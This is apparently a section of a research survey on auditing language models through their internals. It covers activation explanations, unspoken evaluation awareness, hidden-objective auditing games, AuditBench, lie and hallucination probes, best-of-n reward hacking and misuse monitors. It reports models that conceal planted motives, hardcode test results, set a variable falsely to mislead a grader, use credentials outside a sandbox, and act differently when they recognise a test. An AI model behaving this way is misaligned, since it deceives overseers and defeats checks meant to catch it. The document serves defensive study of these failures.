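More training may not reduce false claims either. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in experiments on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, unsupported details increased during training with the standard method. The models and measures differ, so the two results need not conflict. The paper proposes rewarding descriptions for matching a range of compatible activations instead of a single one. It reports that this limits the growth in unsupported details without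 making the descriptions less useful.

An invented detail does limited harm if auditors treat descriptions only as leads, because later steps of the audit should expose it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question, because a question can contain cues for guessing the answer. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so in practice auditors can use it on only a sample of the activations from a long transcript.

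### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers usually detect it when the model writes that it suspects a test. The NLA work looked for cases where signs of it appeared in the activations but not in the text.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model reads that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair. In the transcript researchers examined, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning. But the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

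To measure how common this is, the researchers drew 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade each token's description for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its descriptions was graded positive. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand. By this measure, the rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on real conversations with users who had allowed training on their data.

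Counting a transcript as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware even with no real awareness. The low rates on real traffic show that errors there are much rarer than that, but they could be more common on test transcripts, which contain more language that sounds like a test.

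Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the measure changes as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within noise. They also steered the model's activations towards and away from a representation of being tested, and the measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations. These results are fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but, as the researchers point out, they do not make the percentages meaningful in absolute terms. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens examined, from an answer of several thousand, usually came from outside the relevant passage.

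### Suppressing the awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. To check, auditors can suppress its internal representation of being tested and run the evaluation again. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic computed the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. It then steered the model's activations away from the direction of that difference at every layer, by up to a tenth of a typical activation's size.

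Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the results from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests. Suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than the evaluations suggest. Or it may use the thought "is this a test?" as one way of recognising misuse attempts, in which case the same thought would also protect against attempts by real users.

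Mowshowitz remarked that the second explanation should not be hard to test. If it is right, signs of evaluation awareness should be common in real misuse attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' comparison sets included real traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, and they found low but non-zero awareness across the sets. That counts somewhat against the second explanation, though a measure that misses much of the awareness on the blackmail test could miss it in this traffic too.

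A change in behaviour when the awareness direction is suppressed is hard to interpret without a control, because adding any vector disturbs the model. Suppose a model helps with 2% of harmful requests normally and 5% under suppression. If a random vector of the same size raises the rate to 4.5%, most of the increase comes from the disturbance. If the random vector leaves the rate at 2%, the increase is specific to the awareness direction. Even then, the direction may contain something else that differs between the two prompts, such as general caution.

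Unchanged behaviour is just as easy to misread. Anthropic applied different strengths of suppression on nine alignment evaluations, but six of them showed almost no measured awareness to begin with. Stable behaviour on those six is therefore poor evidence that the model acts the same whether or not it recognises a test. On the other three, both voiced and NLA-measured awareness fell steadily as suppression grew stronger. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the earlier system card, however, steering reduced voiced awareness but, by at least some measures, had little effect on unspoken awareness. Auditors who use this test need a separate measurement to confirm that the suppression worked.

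A successful test that alters a model's activations can estimate how much of its good behaviour in one evaluation depends on one representation. Users will get the unaltered model, so the test cannot show how that model would behave once deployed.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it had "experimented with interpretability methods" in its alignment assessment. It listed attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used NLAs on a training transcript in which the model had been told not to use macros but wrote a script containing one. The script also set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader. The script itself showed that the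 variable's value was wrong, so the descriptions added only a possible motive.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was turning such readings into scores that it could compare across models. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connect a state, such as awareness of a test, to a concrete choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, the share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

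These figures are much higher than most of those from the NLA study, but they come from different transcripts and a different kind of judgement. The post's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. A model that notices a test might point out a flaw in the scenario, refuse something it would otherwise have done, or do something reckless because it treats the consequences as imaginary. These responses call for different adjustments to the audit's conclusions, but a count of transcripts does not distinguish between them.

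The omission matters for Anthropic's other results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model should not leave. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. The improvement may be entirely real, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it would carry over to real work without a measure of how much test awareness contributed. Anthropic says that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

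The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to a separate risk report for the reasons. Internal readings are one input to the assessment, alongside tests of behaviour, monitoring during training and work by outside evaluators, and the summary does not attribute the rating to them in particular.

### The hidden-objective game

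None of this shows how often an audit finds a problem that exists. To measure that, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the best-known exercise of this kind.

The researchers trained a language model to have a hidden motive. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers first trained their model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour by mistake, such as chocolate in recipes or not advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these supposed preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing the motive, and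 three found it.

That success depended heavily on access to the training data, where an auditor could find the invented documents. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one that had never processed the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data. In a real audit, the data responsible for a problem could be rare or spread over many documents, or the problem might not come from any particular data.

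Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game without access to the training data. They used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden motive, trained their NLA only on generic text, and had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15% of runs, and agents without it did so in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

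This is a large relative improvement, though at least 85% of the investigations still failed. The setup helped the NLA in several ways. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. It worked at a layer where earlier research had located a relevant feature, and NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules so that evidence from internals would count as proof of the motive. This change was reasonable because the old rules gave such evidence too little credit, but it makes comparison with earlier results difficult.

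The NLA helped agents explain the model's odd behaviours but did not significantly increase the number they found. When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, search alone worked well and the NLA gave no benefit.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single planted motive gives only a narrow comparison. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess when asked, using two methods, one of which made confessions rarer.

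An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool | What it adds to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many varied openings of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
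| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes many openings for the target's own answers | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts from a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A second answer, with a vector for honesty added to the activations | 22.3% |

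The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Individual cases varied far more than these averages. One behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of a model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools reached 15. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. No white-box tool helped, but user sampling did, because the model wrote user messages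 in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and did not find the cheating. Honesty steering harmed the audits, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might make better use of the same readings, so the benchmark measures the agent and the tool together.

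The benchmark's choice of task may also favour black-box tools. The agent had to name a behaviour, which by definition appears in outputs if the agent finds the right prompt. Internal readings made a bigger difference in the hidden-objective game, where the task was to name a motive that the model concealed. The two sets of results are compatible if readings are more useful for explaining a behaviour than for finding it.

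The planted behaviours are probably easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually legible traces in a model's activations. A problem that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave more diffuse traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which audited models with implanted demographic biases in clinical settings, found that a tool's usefulness also depends on what the researchers planted. Three white-box methods all helped to uncover a racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery score for an age bias by 0.21. Black-box auditing succeeded more often when a model put its bias into words more readily, with a correlation of 0.79.

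### What a clean audit supports

How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one. Let q be the probability of a hidden problem before the audit and d the chance that the audit detects it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a problem after a clean result is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose the probability q that a model has a hidden problem is 10% before an audit, and the audit finds nothing. With a detection rate of 15%, the upper figure from the hidden-objective game, the probability falls only to 8.6%. It falls to 8.0% with a detection rate of 22%, the average across tools for AuditBench's hardest models, and to 4.5% with 58%, the rate of the best AuditBench tool.

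Repeating an audit raises the detection rate less than independent attempts would, because runs with the same tools tend to miss the same things. If each attempt had a 15% chance of finding a problem, sixteen independent attempts would find it 93% of the time. But in AuditBench, an agent that could only chat with the model rarely found the praise for Anthropic researchers, however often it tried. More attempts also produce more wrong guesses that somebody has to rule out. And if a model misbehaves only when nothing suggests it is being tested, the detection rate for that problem may be close to zero, however well the tools detect planted behaviours.

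Models used as auditors may share blind spots with the model they audit. In Anthropic's version of the hidden-objective game, Claude models served as the target, the verbaliser, the investigator and the grader. If they all treat the same kind of answer as normal, their agreement is weak evidence.

A developer can respond by making the audit one part of a larger argument. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on four claims, about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the details of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Each claim has a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable to the extent that they can fail separately, but experience with earlier models presumably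 comes partly from earlier audits with similar tools.

For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report instead claims that the expected harm is low. This conclusion is more natural because no audit can sample every context. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### Whether readings can persuade anyone

When an audit finds something, the finding has to convince people who can delay or withdraw a product. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that readings of a model's internals will ever do this alone, because people will want to see the model do something they can recognise as bad. Redwood's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a detector that flags an action as very harmful, and deliberately so, when human experts cannot see the harm even after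 an explanation. Redwood thinks the flag would not trigger a strong response even if theory and experiments supported the detector extremely well. It expects the same of a deception probe that fires more often when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape.

Under this argument, readings of a model's internals still have several uses. They can help auditors find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, as the autoencoder did for the AI-regulation model. Redwood Research adds that auditors must not search too hard, because enough optimisation can make almost any model look misaligned. Readings can also support one interpretation of behaviour that people have already seen, for example that an act of sabotage was deliberate. Staff who trust the evidence can also tighten the controls on a model without waiting for everyone else to agree.

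One reader replied that interpretability researchers could take the essay as a challenge to explain more clearly to decision-makers what a suspicious probe score means and why it is alarming. That would help, but a decision-maker who knew how badly most published lie probes did on the formatting test would still have good grounds for doubting a probe score. Redwood's claim would be weaker if a detector had a long record of flagging models that later misbehaved openly. Redwood accepts that malign reasoning read from a model's internals could suffice if it also predicted the model's behaviour well.

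The argument also applies more strongly to accusing a model than to doubting a good result. Withdrawing a model is disruptive, so people will demand evidence they can check themselves. Lowering confidence in a clean audit is much less disruptive, and Anthropic already does this when it acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects how far it can trust its assessments.

Redwood suggests that a developer could ensure internal evidence has expensive consequences too by committing to them in advance, perhaps in a legally binding contract. The commitment would have to specify the detector, the threshold and the response before the audit began, while nobody yet knew which result would be inconvenient.

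## Scoring individual answers

Scoring individual answers takes a much better detector than auditing a model's general tendencies, because auditors can combine results from thousands of prompts. Suppose a probe flags 30% of lies and 20% of honest answers. Given 1,000 lies from one model and 1,000 honest answers from another, it flags about 300 and 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the same probe is nearly useless on a single answer. If one answer in ten is a lie, a flag raises the probability that the answer is a lie from 10% to only about 14%.

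Judging a model honest or dishonest overall doesn't show whether a particular answer can be trusted, because an honest model can still make up dates, and a model with a hidden motive may answer most questions truthfully.

### Whose activations the detector reads

A detector can read the activations of the model that wrote the answer, or those of a second model that rereads it. The two sets of activations are the same, apart from rounding, unless the second model has different weights or is missing some of the context, such as a system prompt or the first model's private reasoning. This is because an activation at a given token depends only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that point.

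Whether an answer is a lie can depend entirely on the weights of the model that wrote it. *Telling FIBS* compares two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, and a judge that reads only the text can't tell them apart. A probe on the writers' activations separated them with an AUC of 99.5%, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A second model rereading the text would do no better than the text judge, because the relevant difference is in the writers' weights.

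In a less contrived test, Cooney and colleagues prompted models to lie about trivia and had GPT-5.5 Pro judge the transcripts with the system prompt removed. On Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for a probe. The judge could presumably recognise many of the wrong answers, but it could not determine whether Llama could have answered correctly. On models that write out their reasoning, the judge usually outperformed the probes.

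For detecting hallucinations, the internal state of the model that wrote the text matters much less. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five models and ran each model on text written by the other four. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the reading model's own text. Detection worked better when the reading model was larger and when the writing model was smaller. This suggests that the probes mostly rely on the reading model's knowledge of the subject. If so, a probe on a model that knows the literature better can catch an invented citation even when the writing model produced it without any sign of doubt.

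Obeso and colleagues also tried quoting a sentence back to the model that wrote it and asking whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones, and fine-tuning the models for this task helped only slightly. The activations evidently contain information about errors that is missing from the models' verdicts. A text judge with a search engine can still find information that the models lack, which is why the researchers used one to produce their training labels.

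Scoring an answer from the activations of the model that wrote it also takes less compute, because the model has to compute those activations anyway, and the score is ready as each token appears. Using a model to reread the answer requires a second pass over the text, but it works when the answer comes from a closed model whose activations outsiders cannot record.

### A probe for deception

The Goldowsky-Dill deception probe is meant to detect deception by the model writing an answer. It is trained on plain factual statements paired with system prompts that call for either honesty or deception. According to Cooney and colleagues, the method cuts off the last five words of each statement and fits a linear classifier to the activations of the last five remaining tokens, at one layer. The missing words are often the ones that make the statement true or false, so the probe learns what a model's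 activations look like when it is instructed to deceive. Its usefulness depends on whether lies told for other reasons produce similar activations.

At run time the probe averages its token scores over the answer, excluding any reasoning. The threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of a set of ordinary answers to everyday requests. Cooney and colleagues had to correct how this threshold was set, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small choices, such as which layer to read, greatly change the true positive rate.

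### A probe for invented details

Obeso and colleagues wanted a detector that marks the specific details a model invents, because a long answer mixes true and false claims. They wrote more than 20,000 prompts asking for names, dates, court cases and citations, and collected long answers from the models. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out each specific detail, searched the web for it and labelled it as supported or not, for about $0.70 per answer. The labels are decent but noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia text, the labelling found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

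The detector is a linear probe near the end of the network that estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented detail. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so weighting every token equally would train the probe to flag "born" as well. The loss therefore shifts gradually during training from every token to only the highest-scoring token in each phrase. A phrase's score is the highest score among its tokens.

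A second version adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights inserted into the layers below the probe and trained together with it. For comparison, the researchers used semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Method | AUC, long answers | Invented details caught at 10% false positives | AUC, short trivia answers |
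|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapter | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Both probes did about as well on medical questions that were absent from their training data. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88, although those contain no names or dates to check. Probes trained only on short answers remained about 0.10 AUC behind on long answers, however many training examples they had. The method is weakest when every name and date in an answer is real but the answer connects them incorrectly.

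Obeso and colleagues also made the system stop and say "I don't know" whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted 76% and got 28% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and right answers fell from 212 to 96. The researchers consider that tradeoff impractical for real use. They are probably right for a general assistant, though someone checking legal citations might accept it.

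### When fitting the detector changes the model

Unlike a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, an adapter has weights that alter the activations that produce the next token. Obeso and colleagues report that some models with adapters became more cautious, although the training objective covered only detection. In one example, the original Llama 3.3 70B confidently names the wrong referee, while the adapted model also names a wrong referee but adds that it cannot confirm this. In another, an adapted Llama 3.1 8B cites studies on collagen for arthritis, then says when it reaches the reference list that it could not find them.

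The researchers call the evidence for this effect anecdotal. They show a handful of examples and don't report how often it occurs. They observed it only when they barely penalised changes to the model's behaviour and attached the probe to the last layer. That layer's vector directly determines the next token's probabilities, so training that strengthens a signal for "this is invented" there could plausibly alter the wording as well.

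Even so, building a detector can change the model it measures. An adapter trained on Llama 3.1 8B without a KL penalty lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. Adding a strong KL penalty brought both figures back to the original level or slightly above, while the AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. These AUCs are for text the original model wrote, whereas a deployed adapter would score text the adapted model wrote. The two models hardly differ with the KL penalty, but how well the AUCs carry over without it is unknown.

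### New kinds of lies

Testing a lie detector only on familiar lies reveals little about how well it works, because nobody can list in advance the reasons a model might lie. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, therefore covers several reasons. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three of the dataset's settings as held-out tests. In the first, a model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was close to chance in many *Liars' Bench* settings. Labelling errors may partly explain this result. In the second setting, an automated check of the Llama transcripts disputed the supposedly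 correct answer in 34% of cases marked as lies.

Cooney and colleagues' evaluation is the most careful recent one, because it checks that the models know the truth when they answer falsely. The first part tests prompted lies about trivia on 31 open models, using 64 prompts for honesty and 64 for lying. Detectors generally did better on more capable models. The second part uses 13 models fine-tuned to conceal something, for example by deliberately failing maths questions in English or inventing citations. The researchers kept training examples only if the written reasoning showed the relevant belief. They fitted each detector separately to each of these models. Besides the Goldowsky-Dill probe and their own "did you lie?" follow-up probe, they tested an unrelated-questions classifier, which uses the model's probabilities of yes and no on 50 irrelevant questions asked after its answer.

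| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

To find out whether the fine-tuning or the type of lie caused the drop, the researchers put the instructions for one secret, the user's gender, into an ordinary system prompt instead. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored at chance, so it fails on this type of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. A judge that reads the model's reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected these models because their reasoning was readable.

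*Telling FIBS* reports highly effective probes in this same setting. Its probes were trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and read six layers and many tokens at once, whereas the earlier probes read a single layer. Other models wrote most of the transcripts, so the probes learned mainly from a model's activations as it read lies it had not written, yet they still worked on models telling their own lies. If the result holds up, lies that a model has been trained to tell are detectable, and the earlier probes were too simple. However, the training data are largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning. Success on secrets that one research group trained into models does not yet show that the probes would detect lies that nobody trained a model to tell.

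Other studies disagree about how much varied training data helps. Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models failed when the writing style changed, and that training on several styles restored an AUC of about 0.98 on styles not used in training. But when Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe improved AUC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception afterwards would have improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because reaching it requires knowing which type of deception to expect.

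One problem is that the system prompt often reveals the label. If every lie in a dataset follows "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and every honest answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", a probe can score well by recognising the prompt. When Von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false answer under the conspiracy theorist's prompt, many published probes failed. All eight probes they tested also failed at least one of three further checks: the formatting test, one in which the false answer was the more likely one, and one in which it matched the beliefs of the character being played. Best-of-n depends on the ability to tell good from bad answers to the same prompt.

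### Choosing the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, a model generates several answers and the reader gets only the one that the detector rates highest. This changes the distribution of answers that readers see, although the score of any given text stays the same. Merely displaying a score beside an answer has no such effect. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) scores the candidates using the activations of the model that generated them, so no second model has to reread them.

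Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit on how different it can be. They measure the shift by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made each one. It satisfies

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 0.64 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 4, 2.50 for n = 32 and 4.55 for n = 256. To see where this comes from, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's answers that score below it. Ordinary answers have evenly spread ranks. The best of n has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density is ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n), the expression above.

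Beirami and colleagues show that the expression, which earlier papers treated as the exact shift, can be far too high when answers repeat. If a model gives one of two equally likely answers, the shift never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The expression is close for long answers, which rarely repeat. The same density never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

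Neither limit depends on how good the detector is. For example, suppose 60% of a model's answers are true and score 0.9, 39% are false and score 0.2, and 1% are false but score 0.99 because of a detector error.

| n | Limit on the shift (nats) | Actual shift (nats) | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 94% |
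| 32 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 72% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 8% |

With four draws, choosing the highest-scoring answer mostly removes false answers that the detector recognises. With 256 draws, 92% of pools contain at least one answer that the detector overrates, and such an answer is always selected. The detector is no worse than it was with four draws, but a larger pool is more likely to include one of its rare mistakes. Anyone watching only the average score would see steady improvement as the number of draws increases.

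*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) names and defines this pattern, in which true quality falls beyond some amount of selection while the score and the shift keep rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. It adds that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but does not remove it.

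The decline isn't inevitable. If answers with higher scores are more often true, right up to the highest scores, drawing more answers can only help. This is hard to check because the highest-scoring of 256 answers typically comes from the top 0.4% of scores, and a test set of 1,000 answers contains only about four in that range. An AUC of 0.90 gives almost no information about answers in that range. In hallucination work by Prasad and colleagues, selection by probe kept improving up to n = 256, so overrated answers must have been rare. If they made up one draw in 10,000 instead of one in 100, a pool of 256 would include one only about 2.5% of the time.

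The AUC can also mislead because it usually compares answers to different questions. A probe that has only learned which questions are hard may have a high AUC but be no help in choosing between answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested how well probes make this choice in models that run the same layers several times. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers among the four candidates, a probe picked a right answer 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, picked a right answer 35 times. On a second pool of 32 questions, the probe was right 27 times and the selector 24, a difference too small to mean much. A probe that selects by length would favour whatever length it associates with right answers, and this bias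 would get worse as the number of candidates grew.

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so switching it off immediately restores the model's original distribution of answers. This is no longer true if the developer then trains the model on the winning answers, as Beirami and colleagues say Meta did for Llama 2, or uses the detector to decide which answers human labellers examine before such training.

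## Monitoring a model in service

A monitor in service scores every exchange between users and a model, and almost all are harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alerts. Developers therefore run a probe that takes little compute on everything and send the exchanges it flags to a slower, more accurate check. They have used such monitors mostly against misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda called misuse probes the only important use of model internals that anyone had really demonstrated by early 2026.

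### Running a probe during generation

As the model processes a prompt and writes its answer, the serving software passes each token's activations from the chosen layers to the probe, which returns a score. The software uses these scores to update a running score for the exchange, which it compares with a threshold. It can therefore act before the answer is finished, or before it starts if the prompt alone takes the running score past the threshold.

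Reading a model's activations takes little extra computation because the model computes them anyway. A linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself needs about 140 billion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, estimates that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

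A token's score says little about the exchange as a whole, so the system has to combine scores. Anthropic's system uses a moving average of the form

m(t) = α z(t) + (1 − α) m(t − 1)

where z(t) is the score of the newest token and α sets how quickly the average forgets. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 2.5, a single token scoring 4 among zeros raises the average to 2 and causes no alert. Two such tokens in a row raise it to 3 and cause one. The software has to store only one number between tokens.

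The labels used to train such a probe apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem when two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns to weapons. If every token counts equally, the shared opening is labelled harmful once and harmless once, and the probe learns to give it a one-half probability of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by the exponential of its smoothed score. The low-scoring opening then gets almost no weight in the harmful conversation, so the probe can treat it as harmless. A high-scoring token anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty, which suits a system where one alert stops the answer.

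### What an alert can trigger

The least intrusive response to an alert is to log it. This doesn't affect the user if the alert is false, but it also doesn't stop a harmful answer. A second automated check adds computation and perhaps a short delay. Human review takes time and lets another person read the conversation. A refusal prevents harm immediately, but every false alert then denies an answer to a user who did nothing wrong. The same probe can have several thresholds, with a low one that triggers a second check and a high one that triggers a refusal.

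The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) are good enough for some of these responses but not for others. The researchers trained them on activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, including ordinary requests for medical or investment advice. They used conversations written by GPT-4o for training and tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them with human-written text. The mean AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models that read the text, and the probes used about a millionth of the compute.

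At a false positive rate of 1%, however, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the probe would raise 4,300 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones per million conversations. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor most of the language models could work alone where false alerts directly affect users. As a first filter, the probe can run at a much higher false positive rate and miss fewer cases.

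### Base rates and a second check

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is only about 8%, even though it performs better than most probes in published tests.

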